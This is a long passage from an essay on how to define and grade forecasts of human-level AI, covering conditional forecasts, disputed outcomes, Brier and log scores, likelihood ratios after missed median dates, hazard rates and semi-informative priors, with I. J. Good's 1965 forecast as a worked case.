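Later evidence is mixed. Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* in November, and proving unsolved theorems was one of Amodei's examples of what powerful AI could do. According to Anthropic's figures, cited by Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but Greenblatt's first condition requires nearly 100%. He had said that even if AI kept to the fast path through June 2026, he would put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at only about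 15%. The forecast remains open until July 2027.

### A forecast without a definition

The annual State of AI Report grades its predictions a year later. The last of the nine forecasts in its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The other eight describe events that someone could look for, such as a card company's rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents.

Lee argues that nobody can grade the AGI forecast, because at the end of 2027 some people will say AGI is here, others will say it is far off, and neither side will be able to prove the other wrong. Lee contrasts this forecast with one for 2025, which predicted that a major retailer would get more than 5% of its online sales from AI agents and that spending on agent advertising would reach $5 billion. Agents did buy things, but the report could still mark the 2025 forecast as a miss because the forecast set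 thresholds.

Lee also gives the case for leaving AGI undefined, which is that people disagree on the definition and choosing one largely decides the answer. But a forecaster can deal with this by giving a date for each of two or three definitions. "AGI 2027" also lacks a probability, so even an agreed definition would not make it a median forecast.

### Feasible, built, announced or deployed

The arrival date also depends on which stage counts. The survey question about occupations is about when machines *could* be built. Anthropic's forecast is about building powerful AI, which the company might at first keep to itself. Metaculus uses the date someone first publicly describes a system that meets the criteria, and LEAP requires a system on sale at a limited cost.

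The delay between building a model and announcing it can determine whether a forecast counts as correct. Anthropic began using its model Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, six weeks later. A forecast that such a model would exist by the end of March would be correct if the model only had to be built by then, but wrong if it also had to be announced.

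Suppose a company finishes training a human-level system in November 2028, announces it in February 2029 and puts it on sale that June at twenty times the cost of human labour. The price falls to five times the cost of labour in 2030. A forecast of arrival by the end of 2028 is correct only if "arrival" means that the system is feasible or has been built. Under LEAP's criteria, the arrival year would be 2030, and a forecast about AI replacing half of office workers would come true later still.

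A judge on 1 January 2029 wouldn't know about a system that a company had kept secret, so any "no" given that day should be provisional. Public models are an unreliable guide to what companies have built. The AGI Society reported that in September 2026 OpenAI put forward a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said the proposed proof came from an unreleased model stronger than Astra. Metaculus allows for late discoveries by backdating. If judges decide in 2030 that a system described in December 2028 met the criteria, the recorded date is December 2028.

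### When a condition fails

Many forecasts of human-level AI are conditional. Legg's 2011 forecasts assumed no global catastrophe, and the HLMI surveys assume no major disruption to science. The AI Futures Project announced in August 2026 that its forecasts assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible". Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for political and other non-technical delays, although some of its forecasters assumed there would be none.

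A conditional forecast is void if its condition fails. For example, someone who gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 if governments don't halt large training runs has made no claim about what happens if they do. To get an overall forecast, the judge also needs the forecaster's probability of a halt and their probability of AGI by 2030 given a halt. If these are 20% and 10%, the overall chance of AGI by 2030 is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%, so the overall median is later than 2030.

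When a forecast's condition fails, something else may still have caused the delay, so the judge should check when the condition failed and how fast AI was progressing before then. Suppose a forecast made at the start of 2026 gives 50% by the end of 2029, and governments halt large training runs from July 2028 to July 2029. In the two and a half years before the halt, AI made only the progress the forecaster had expected in a year and a half, or 60% of the expected pace. At that pace, four years without a halt would have produced 2.4 years' worth of expected progress. With the halt, the total is 1.8. The halt accounts for 0.6 years of the 2.2-year shortfall, and slow progress accounts for the rest. The forecast is still void by its own terms, but the slow progress is evidence against the forecaster's view of AI. This check requires interim predictions, because a median date alone doesn't imply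 a pace.

The condition also needs a threshold, because "as fast as is technically feasible" is so strict that almost any regulation could void the forecast. By July 2026, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies had signed a call for tools to manage the speed of AI development, but such a call does not by itself count as a slowdown.

If a halt voids forecasts that miss, it should also void forecasts that hit, even though AGI that arrives on time despite a halt would almost certainly have arrived by then without one. Counting the hits but not the misses would make forecasters look more accurate than they are.

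### Scoring a disputed outcome

Sometimes the evidence will leave judges unsure whether AGI arrived by the date. If they think there is a 30% chance that it did, they can score the forecast once as if AGI had arrived and once as if it had not, then average the two scores with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. They can use the Brier score, for example, which for a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Arrival counts as 1 and no arrival as 0, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave arrival a probability of *p* then gets 0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*².

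| Chance given to arrival by the date | Score if it arrived | Score if it did not | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

The dispute doesn't change the score of a median forecast on its own date, because 50% scores 0.25 either way. But if one forecaster gave 20% and another gave 80%, the ruling determines which of them scores better. The formula can be rewritten as (*p* − 0.3)² + 0.21. The 0.21 comes from the judges' uncertainty and is the same for everyone, so the forecaster closest to 30% gets the best score.

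The 30% has to be a probability, not a share of votes. If ten judges each think arrival is 30% likely and vote for the more likely answer, none of them will vote yes. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out a related problem with a LEAP question about AI in 2030. Respondents predicted what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, and that percentage is not the probability that the scenario happens. The institute revised its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

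Experts can also miss events that have already happened. In the 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027. Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) that three judges agreed an AI had reached this level in 2019. Some respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something already done. Even so, a panel voting on whether human-level AI has arrived should at least see the evidence first.

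Averaging works when judges agree on the definition of AGI but are unsure of the facts. If they agree about what the AI can do but disagree about whether to call it AGI, a weight of 0.3 would hide the reason for the dispute, so they should give a separate score for each definition. In either case, they should also publish the unweighted scores. For the forecaster who gave 80%, the record would list 0.04 if AGI had arrived, 0.64 if it had not, and 0.46 with a 30% weight on arrival.

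## Measuring what one missed date shows

When human-level AI has clearly not arrived by a forecaster's 50% date, anyone judging the forecast still has to decide how much this counts against it. An old forecast makes a good test case because nobody disputes the outcome. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He concluded that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century, though he presented his conclusions as mainly his own opinions.

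Nobody had built the machine Good forecast by 2000. An online catalogue, The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), lists the forecast as "Closed (falsified)". But Good said only that the machine was more probable than not, which allows for nearly a 50% chance that it would not be built. Whether the missed date refutes his forecast depends on what counts as refuting a statement about probability.

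### What Good claimed

"More probable than not" means only that the probability is above 50%. Good could have meant 51%, which leaves a 49% chance that the century would end without the machine, or 70%, which leaves 30%. His sentence also claimed that the machine would be the last invention people need make, and two claims together can't be more probable than either one alone. If Good thought the second claim was 90% likely once someone had built the machine, he must have given the machine itself a chance of at least 0.5/0.9, or about 56%.

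Good gave other dates at other times. Muehlhauser (2016) found that in 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". In 1962 he guessed 1978 for the explosive progress that would follow. In 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. The calculations below treat the 1965 sentence as a 50% chance by the end of 2000, the reading most favourable to him.

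### Did the year 2000 refute him?

The argument for the archive's verdict is that a forecast's date means nothing unless the forecast can fail on that date. The State of AI Report grades its predictions on this principle: "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It marked the prediction as a miss in 2019 and kept that grade, even though chips were central to US export controls by 2022.

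Without such a rule, a forecaster can wait until almost any prediction comes true. The AI pioneer John McCarthy said in 1977 that he thought AI would take "five to 500 years", so the passing of time can't prove him wrong before 2477. Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”* includes a passage on the Roman physician Galen, who wrote that everyone who drank a certain treatment soon recovered, except those it didn't help, so no patient could have proved him wrong. If the end of the century didn't count against Good's forecast, it is fair to ask what would have.

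The case against the verdict is that Good never said the machine *would* arrive. A 50% forecast gives both outcomes the same probability, so neither can contradict it. Tetlock calls the mistake the "wrong side of maybe" fallacy. People treat any probability above 50% as a "yes" and any below it as a "no", then mark the forecaster right or wrong. If Good had written that the machine was slightly *less* probable than not, the archive would have had no reason to list him, although a forecast of 49% is practically the same as one of 51%.

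Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe relative frequency as the usual measure of risk. No one can check Good's probability that way either, because the period from 1965 to 2000 happened only once.

A third view is that the miss counts against Good only in comparison with other forecasts. Someone who in 1965 gave the machine a 2% chance of existing by 2000 does better than Good, because they gave the actual outcome a higher probability, while someone who gave the machine a 90% chance does worse. This view avoids the fallacy because it uses the probability itself, not just which side of 50% it falls on. It also allows a forecast to fail, since a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a very low probability loses heavily. It is the most useful of the three views for a judge because it measures how much a miss counts, but it needs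 a defence against people who want a probability forecast to be simply true or false.

### Why probability statements resist falsification

"All swans are white" rules out black swans, so one black swan refutes it. Popper (1959) pointed out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that probability statements rule out nothing observable. If a coin is fair, a run of a thousand heads is extremely unlikely but possible, and we should even expect one in a long enough series of tosses. So no finite number of tosses can contradict the claim that the coin is fair.

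This was a serious problem for Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable. He showed that, without some restriction, people could use probability to explain away anything. For example, someone could claim that particles move at random and have followed the law of gravity so far only by chance. His solution was a methodological rule that scientists should neglect extremely small probabilities and never explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents.

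Popper didn't fix how small the probability has to be, but he mentions 0.001 and 0.000001 as examples. A missed median had a probability of 0.5, which is 500 times the larger of these. His rule also requires a deviation that experimenters can reproduce, because nobody can check whether a single strange observation was a mistake. Since nobody can rerun the years from 1965 to 2000, the rule, applied strictly, would not falsify Good's forecast even if he had given the machine a 99.9% chance.

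A small probability of the observed result isn't enough on its own to reject a hypothesis. If someone tosses a fair coin a million times, the chance of exactly 500,000 heads is only about 0.0008, even though that is the most likely number of heads. If we rejected every hypothesis that made the observed result improbable, we would reject the fair coin even on the strongest evidence for it that a million tosses could give.

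In 1971 the philosopher Donald Gillies proposed a falsifying rule that deals with this. We reject a hypothesis when the result falls in the tail of the distribution it predicts. The tail must have a low total probability, and each result in it must be much less probable than the most likely result. With the conventional 5% limit on the tail, we would reject the hypothesis that a coin is fair if a million tosses gave 400,000 heads, but not if they gave 500,000. Popper called the proposal "a most important contribution" in a 1972 note.

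A missed median is far from meeting this 5% threshold, because the forecast gave a 50% probability to no arrival by that date. Even a missed 90% date, with a probability of 10%, doesn't meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* illustrates the ordinary statistical test with a student who answers five questions in a row correctly, when a guesser would have an even chance on each. A guesser would do this with probability 1/2⁵, or about 3%, so we may decide that the student wasn't guessing. One missed median is as much evidence against a forecaster as one correct answer is against the student's guessing.

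*Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (Dawid, 2004) combines Popper's approach with the view that probabilities are personal beliefs. But its method tests a theory by events to which the theory gives a probability of 1, so it can't refute a single 50% forecast either.

### The likelihood ratio

A judge can compare two forecasts with Bayes' theorem. Call the median forecast M and its rival R, and suppose the judge starts with some probability that each is the better description of the chances. After a miss, those probabilities become:

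- P(M | miss) = P(M) × P(miss | M) / P(miss)
- P(R | miss) = P(R) × P(miss | R) / P(miss)

Dividing the second line by the first cancels P(miss), which is the same in both. The new odds on the rival are then the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(miss | R) / P(miss | M). This ratio measures how much more probable the outcome was under R than under M. For a missed date, it is R's survival probability divided by M's.

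If a rival gave human-level AI only a 2% chance of arriving by the date, the rival gave a 98% chance to the date passing without it. The forecaster whose median was that date gave this outcome 50%, so the miss favors the rival by 0.98/0.50, or about 2 to 1. A judge who began with equal odds should now give the rival a 66% chance of having had the better forecast and the median forecaster 34%.

Many rivals are less extreme. An exponential forecast has a constant hazard rate, meaning that as long as AI hasn't arrived, its chance of arriving in the next year stays the same. If the median waiting time is m years, the survival probability halves every m years, so S(t) = 2^(−t/m). A rival with an exponential forecast and twice the median waiting time would give a survival probability of 2^(−1/2), or 71%, on the first forecaster's median date. The first forecaster gave 50%, so the miss favors the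 rival by only 1.4 to 1.

Each case in the table below starts from equal odds. The last two rows cover a missed 90% date, and the first of them assumes that the rival gave a 2% chance by that date. Both forecasts in the rows with doubled medians are exponential.

| What the forecaster missed | Rival | Chance of the miss: forecaster | Chance of the miss: rival | Ratio against the forecaster | Forecaster's new share |
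|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% date | Gave 2% by that date | 50% | 98% | 2.0 | 34% |
| 50% date | Twice the median | 50% | 71% | 1.4 | 41% |
| 90% date | Gave 2% by that date | 10% | 98% | 9.8 | 9% |
| 90% date | Twice the median | 10% | 32% | 3.2 | 24% |

A missed median can count against a forecaster by at most 2 to 1, because the forecaster gave the miss a probability of 50% and no rival could have given it more than 100%. For a missed 90% date, the limit is 10 to 1, because the forecaster gave the miss a probability of only 10%. These limits hold whatever the best rival forecast was, which is useful because a judge often doesn't know it.

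A miss can also favour a forecaster over a rival who predicted an earlier date. If both forecasts were exponential and the rival's median was half as long, the forecaster gave the miss a probability of 50% and the rival gave it 25%, so the miss favours the forecaster by 2 to 1. Good's own 1970 forecast may be such a rival to his vaguer sentence of 1965. If "1994 ± 10" describes a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, it implied a chance of about 25% that the century would end without the machine, and the miss favours the 1965 sentence by as much as 2 to 1.

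Good's miss is not very damaging when his forecast is compared with those of other experts. Muehlhauser describes a 1972 survey that asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later. If we interpolate linearly between the 20-year and 50-year marks, about 36% expected it by the end of 2000 and 64% didn't. If we treat those shares as one forecaster's probabilities, the miss counts 0.64/0.50, or about 1.3 to 1, against Good. The comparison is crude because the survey came seven years after his paper, asked about a less demanding machine and didn't record how confident the respondents were.

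A weakness of the likelihood ratio, as Mayo (2018) points out in *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, is that showing one hypothesis made the outcome more probable than another doesn't falsify either. Suppose one forecaster gave a 90% chance of arrival by 2000 and another gave 95%. The miss favours the first by 2 to 1, but both did badly. Mayo says that people who rely on such comparisons can still reject hypotheses if they add a rule, such as rejecting any whose probability has become low enough. They would then have to show that the rule doesn't often go wrong.

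The limit of 1/S(t) helps with this because it can show that a forecast did badly even if the only rival on record did worse. In Mayo's terms, though, no sensible rule could reject a forecaster for one missed median. If the forecaster and a rival start at equal odds, one missed median can lower the forecaster's share from 50% to no less than 33%.

### The log score and the bet

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. In base 2, it is measured in bits, and the best possible score is 0. A missed median scores log₂ 0.5 = −1. The rival who gave a 98% chance of no arrival scores −0.03, and a forecaster who gave a 90% chance of arrival by the missed date scores −3.3. The first two scores differ by 0.97, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, 1.96. The difference between two log scores therefore contains the same information as the likelihood ratio,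 but each forecaster's score doesn't depend on the choice of rival.

Good used both quantities in the 1965 paper, though for a theory of meaning, not for grading forecasts. He measured the information in a proposition as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is its initial probability, and he called the logarithm of a likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence". By his measure, the news that the century had ended without an ultraintelligent machine gave him slightly more than one bit of information, about as much as the result of a coin toss.

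*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (Shafer, 2019) turns the same arithmetic into a bet. In Shafer's "testing by betting", a forecaster who states probabilities offers to sell any bet at the price those probabilities imply. A critic buys one, and the betting score is the factor by which the bet multiplies the critic's money. If the forecaster gives a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2030, a ticket that pays $2 if it has not arrived by then costs $1, so a miss doubles the critic's money and gives a betting score of 2.

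Doubling the stake isn't much evidence. Shafer suggests that multiplying it by 5 might merit attention, and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. A critic who bets on lateness multiplies the stake by 5 if the forecaster misses an 80% date, and by 100 if the forecaster misses a 99% date. The usual 5% test is also a bet, one that multiplies the stake by 20. Betting language makes the role of luck harder to forget, because everyone knows that a person can win an even-odds bet without knowing anything.

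Some critics should prefer a different bet to the ticket that pays only if AI is late. For a critic who gives AI a 2% chance of arriving by the forecast date, the better bet pays 0.98/0.50, or $1.96, if AI is late and 0.02/0.50, or 4 cents, if it isn't. Under the median forecast this bet is also worth 0.5 × 1.96 + 0.5 × 0.04 = $1, so the price is fair, and the score is exactly the likelihood ratio. The critic gives up 4 cents of winnings to avoid losing everything if AI arrives on time. Scores from successive bets multiply, so a score that falls to zero stays at zero.

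Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, objected that countless betting scores are possible and that researchers need a reason connected to their study's aims for choosing one. Choosing is easy when a judge compares two forecasts, because the rival forecast determines the bet. The objection is stronger when no rival has written down any probabilities, and the judge can then report only the limit of 2 to 1.

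Shafer also requires the critic to declare the bet before anyone knows the outcome. Someone who said in 2001 that they would have bet against Good has no betting score. Similarly, a rival can gain on a forecaster only if the rival has also published a forecast.

### Scoring each year separately

Counting each year without human-level AI as a separate failure doesn't show that 2 to 1 is too lenient. Suppose a forecaster in 1990 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within ten years, and it didn't arrive. A critic could count ten failures, one for each year, instead of one. But the forecaster could just as easily count ten successes, because the forecast gave AI only a small chance of arriving in each year, so "no arrival" was always the more likely result.

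Counting each year without human-level AI as evidence against a forecast, in addition to the missed median date, counts the same evidence more than once. If the forecast is exponential with a ten-year median, the chance of getting through any one year without AI is 2^(−1/10), or 93.3%, and the chance of getting through ten is 0.933¹⁰, or 50%. The log-score penalty is a tenth of a bit for each year and one bit for all ten. A critic who bets against arrival every year at the forecast's odds and reinvests the winnings multiplies the stake by 1.072 each time, doubling it after ten years.

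This works for any forecast, whatever its shape, because the chance of getting through a year is the survival probability at its end divided by the survival probability at its start. The imaginary forecaster with a median of 2031 had survival probabilities of 94%, 84%, 70%, 58% and 50% at the ends of 2027 to 2031. The product is:

0.94 × (0.84/0.94) × (0.70/0.84) × (0.58/0.70) × (0.50/0.58) = 0.50

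Every number except the last cancels. For the same reason, a judge who calculates one likelihood ratio at the end of 2031 and another at the end of 2032 should not multiply them, because the later ratio already includes the earlier one.

The Brier score doesn't have this property. In the exponential case, the forecaster gave a 6.7% chance of arrival in each year and scores 0.067², or 0.0045, for each year without AI. That looks excellent, but the same forecast scores 0.25 on a single question about the whole decade. A forecaster could improve an average Brier score just by splitting one question into many. This is a good reason to use the log score for an event that can happen in any year but only once.

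### How late is too late

The evidence against a forecast grows as the wait continues. By any date t, lateness can count against the forecast by at most 1/S(t) to 1, where S(t) is the probability the forecast gave to arrival after t. How quickly this limit rises depends on the forecast's shape. The next table compares an exponential forecast with a log-normal one, both with a median of ten years. The log-normal has a spread (σ) of 0.36, close to the 0.37 calculated for Legg's blog post of December 2011.

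| Years without arrival | Survival, exponential | Most it can count | Survival, log-normal | Most it can count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2 to 1 | 50% | 2 to 1 |
| 15 | 35% | 3 to 1 | 13% | 8 to 1 |
| 18 | 29% | 3 to 1 | 5% | 20 to 1 |
| 20 | 25% | 4 to 1 | 2.7% | 37 to 1 |
| 30 | 12.5% | 8 to 1 | 0.1% | 880 to 1 |
| 43 | 5% | 20 to 1 | 0.003% | 39,000 to 1 |

The exponential forecast leaves a 5% chance that human-level AI has not arrived when 2^(−t/10) = 0.05, which gives t = 10 × log₂ 20, or about 43 years. For the log-normal, 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre, so t = 10 × e^(1.645 × 0.36), or about 18 years. If human-level AI has not arrived after 18 years, someone who started with equal odds between the two forecasts should favour the exponential by 5.6 to 1, even though the odds were still equal at 10 years, the median of both forecasts.

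The 5% line is only a convention, but it lets someone judging a forecast write down a date in advance. The forecast in Legg's December 2011 blog post reaches that line in about the middle of 2039, if its dates refer to the starts of the years.

Good gave no curve, so his forecast could be in either condition. Counting from the start of 1965, the end of 2000 is 36 years away and the end of 2026 is 62. An exponential forecast with his median would have given a 30% chance that no machine fits his definition by the end of 2026, and that chance would fall to 5% only around 2120. A log-normal forecast with the same median and a spread of 0.36 would have given a chance of about 7%, falling to 5% in early 2030. The archive's verdict of "falsified" was much too early on the first curve and may be only a few years early on the second.

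Predictions stated without a probability can look far worse. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Simon gave no probability, but if he had meant 50%, an exponential forecast would have given such a long delay a chance of about 6%. The narrower log-normal forecast would have given it less than 1 in 10,000, which would make the miss hard to defend as bad luck.

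A forecaster can also limit how much lateness counts against the forecast by giving some probability to "never". The imaginary forecaster with a median of 2031 gave "never" a 10% chance, so lateness can't count more than 10 to 1 against that forecast. This is fair because it leaves less probability for the years when AI might arrive, so the forecaster gets a worse log score if AI does arrive.

Good's 1959 guess shows how large this effect can be. He made it on the condition that someone would succeed within 100 years, which he called "odds on", meaning more likely than not. If his factor of one and a half marks one standard deviation, the spread is about 0.41, and the chance of still having no useful artificial brain by the end of 2000 was about 3.6%, given that condition. If we ignored the condition, the miss would count up to 28 to 1 against him. If he gave the condition 60%, the overall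 chance was 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.036, or 42%, and the miss counts at most 2.4 to 1.

### Arrival long before the median

A forecast can also be wrong because the event comes early. With a ten-year median, the log-normal forecast gives only a 5% chance of arrival within the first five and a half years, so an arrival that early should surprise the forecaster as much as an 18-year wait. The exponential forecast with the same median gives a 5% chance of arrival within the first nine months.

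Once human-level AI has arrived, someone judging the forecasts knows the year it arrived rather than only a lower bound, and can compare how much probability each forecast gave that year.

| Arrival during | Exponential | Log-normal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | 5.4% | 0.5% | 11 to 1 for the exponential |
| Year 11 | 3.3% | 10.4% | 3 to 1 for the log-normal |
| Year 31 | 0.8% | 0.03% | 28 to 1 for the exponential |

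The log-normal forecaster does badly if AI arrives in year 4 and well if it arrives in year 11, because a narrow forecast gains when the event happens close to its median and loses heavily when it doesn't. A judge who looked only at the median date would miss this difference and give both forecasters the same verdict in every row.

Arrival of human-level AI by the median date would count much more heavily against a sceptic who gave it a 2% chance than a missed date would count against the median forecaster. A missed date favours the sceptic by at most 2 to 1. Arrival by the date favours the median forecaster by 0.50/0.02, or 25 to 1, so a judge who began with equal odds should then give the median forecaster a 96% chance of having had the better forecast.

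## Revising the forecast after the date passes

A forecaster whose 50% date passes without human-level AI needs a new date. If they have learned nothing else, anyone with their old probability distribution can calculate the new date. If they publish a different one, they must also have changed their mind about something else, and it is reasonable to ask what.

### Removing the years that have passed

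The forecaster removes the probability they gave to the years that are now over, then scales up the rest until it adds up to 100%. If c is today's date, the chance of arrival by a later date t becomes:

(F(t) − F(c)) / S(c)

On the missed median date, F(c) and S(c) are both 50%, so this equals 2F(t) − 1, which reaches 50% when F(t) is 75%. The new median is therefore the old 75% date. Likewise, the new 10% date is the old 55% date, and the new 90% date is the old 95% date.

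The change can be large. The imaginary forecaster with a median at the end of 2031 would have to revise like this:

| Period | Chance given at the end of 2026 | Chance if AI has not arrived by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 50% | 0% |
| 2032 | 6% | 12% |
| 2033–2040 | 14% | 28% |
| 2041–2100 | 12% | 24% |
| After 2100 | 8% | 16% |
| Never | 10% | 20% |

The revised probability is only 40% by the end of 2040. If the next 24 percentage points are spread evenly over the following sixty years, the new median is the end of 2065, 34 years later than the one that was missed. If AI still hasn't arrived by 2100, "never" will make up 10 of the original forecast's 18 remaining points, or 56%, so the forecast will no longer have a median date.

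Legg's two 2011 statements lead to different revisions. The log-normal curve in his blog post reaches 75% in 2031, about four years after its median, while the wider curve from the interview reaches 75% in about 2038, ten years after its median.

Forecasters should also revise before the median date, because each year without human-level AI eliminates the probability they had assigned to that year. By the end of 2028, the imaginary forecaster's median should have moved from the end of 2031 to early 2034. Non-arrival can never make a median earlier. The new median is the date when the original forecast's probability of non-arrival falls to half its present value. Since the present value is below 100%, half of it is below 50%, so the new median comes after the old one.

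A forecaster who keeps the same date for years is therefore becoming more optimistic. Legg gave 2028 as his median in 2011 and again in October 2023. The curve from his 2011 interview implied about a one in three chance that human-level AI would arrive by October 2023. Since it had not, the passage of time alone should have moved his median to about 2034. By keeping to 2028, he in effect moved his forecast about six years earlier, assuming he had the same kind of AI in mind both times.

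### How the hazard rate sets the delay

How far the median moves depends on the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in the next year if it hasn't happened yet. The three forecasts below all have a median of ten years. Their survival probabilities after t years are 2^(−(t/10)^k), with k equal to 1, 2 and ½, so their hazard rates are constant, rising and falling, respectively.

| Hazard rate | Chance of arrival in year 1 | Chance in year 11, after ten years without arrival | Further wait to the new median |
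|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6.7% | 6.7% | 10 years |
| Rising | 0.7% | 13.5% | 4 years |
| Falling | 19.7% | 3.3% | 30 years |

The constant hazard rate gives the exponential forecast, whose median is always ten years away. A rising rate suits someone who thinks AI is getting steadily closer to a requirement they can roughly estimate, such as an amount of computing power.

A forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance of arrival often falls over time because the forecaster is uncertain how hard the problem is. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 10% a year or 1% a year, which averages 5.5%. The chance of ten years passing without arrival is 35% in the first case and 90% in the second, so after ten such years the forecaster should give the faster rate only a 28% chance. The average then falls to 3.5% a year, even though the problem has not become harder.

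A missed median can delay one forecast much more than another. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would give up its human software engineers to keep using. Kokotajlo's 50% date was November 2027 and his 90% date was April 2030. Lifland's were January 2030 and October 2070. If a log-normal curve joins each pair of dates, Kokotajlo's 75% date is in late 2028 and Lifland's is in about 2040. If each median passed without an automated coder and nothing else changed the forecasts, these 75% dates would become the new medians, about one year later for Kokotajlo and ten years later for Lifland.

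### The hope function

As you wait for an event, it can become less likely to happen at all but more likely to happen next. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) studied this in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* with a problem about a lost letter. An assistant puts letters in a desk 80% of the time and otherwise leaves them somewhere else. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. You open the drawers one by one and find nothing.

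If the desk has n drawers, the letter had a chance L₀ of being in it, and i drawers have turned out empty, then:

- the chance that the letter is in the desk is L₀(n − i) / (n − L₀i)
- the chance that it is in the next drawer is L₀ / (n − L₀i)

With each empty drawer, the first chance falls and the second rises:

| Empty drawers | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
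| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

In the study, 61 students were given this problem and an equivalent one about waiting for a late bus that may have stopped running. Each student answered two versions, one about the long-term chance and one about the next step. Only 12 got the direction of change right for both, and nobody who had to give numbers got all three right. In 81 of the 122 answers, students had kept one of the chances fixed. Some kept the chance for the whole desk at 80% however many drawers were empty. Others kept the chance for each drawer at 10%, so the chance for the desk fell 10 points with each empty drawer.

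A student outside the main group solved both problems by imagining ten places, eight drawers and two other places, and counting those that remained. Falk and colleagues then redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. In a later survey of 109 students, 44% gave the right long-term chances for this desk and 67% gave the right chances for the next drawer, but none of them could then solve the bus problem.

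Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2034, and a 20% chance of arriving later or never. If it has not arrived after four years, the forecaster should lower the probability of arrival by 2034 from 80% to 67% and raise the probability of arrival in the coming year from 10% to 17%. Both changes follow from the original forecast, though a critic may suspect that they contradict each other.

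When someone searches a desk for a lost item, each empty drawer makes the next one more likely to hold it, because the desk has a last drawer. Nobody knows the last year in which human-level AI could arrive, so this reasoning works only for forecasters who think they know roughly when that year is.

### A forecast made from past failure

Davidson built his method of "semi-informative priors" for people who claim no such knowledge. The method treats each year of AI research as a trial that might have produced AGI, with the same unknown chance of success each time, and estimates that chance from the failures.

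The oldest version is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible yearly chance of success as equally likely. After n failures, it gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. If we count 64 failed years from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the field began, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that people at the conference should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. That starting assumption is absurdly optimistic, and it still partly inflates the 20% figure.

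Davidson let the user choose the starting point. If the first trial has a 1/N chance of success, the chance for the next trial after n failures is:

E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v)

The larger the number of "virtual successes", v, the more slowly the forecaster learns from failure. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example with a 1/100 chance of success on the first trial. After 100 failures, the chance on the next trial is 1/200 if v is 1, but 1/110 if v is 10.

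Davidson mostly used v = 1 and put the first-trial chance somewhere between 1/1000 and 1/100, after looking at how long other ambitious technologies had taken. With 1/300, the chance of AGI in the next year, after 64 years of failure, is 1/364, and the chance by 2036 is 4%. When he counted trials by growth in research effort or computing power instead of by years, the central figures rose to 8% and 15%, because a period of fast growth contains more trials. He combined the three, assigned 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and got a central estimate of 8% by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

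In this calculation, 64 years without AGI reduce its yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, a fall of less than a fifth. Davidson concluded that past failure is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036, and that anyone who puts the probability well below 5% must have started out expecting AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years.

The method also moves the median date later quickly. When v is 1, the median wait after n failures is N + n − 1 years, so each failed year makes the remaining wait a year longer and moves the median date two years later. A forecaster using this rule would be updating correctly, even though they would look ridiculous to anyone who expected forecast dates to stay fixed.

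The main objection is that the method leaves out evidence about how close AI is. From the end of 2020 to the end of 2026, the version with yearly trials and a first-trial chance of 1/300 lowers the chance for the next year from 0.275% to 0.270%, regardless of what AI learned to do in between. Davidson listed this weakness and presented the result as a starting point that other evidence should change. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, since AI was then far from general.

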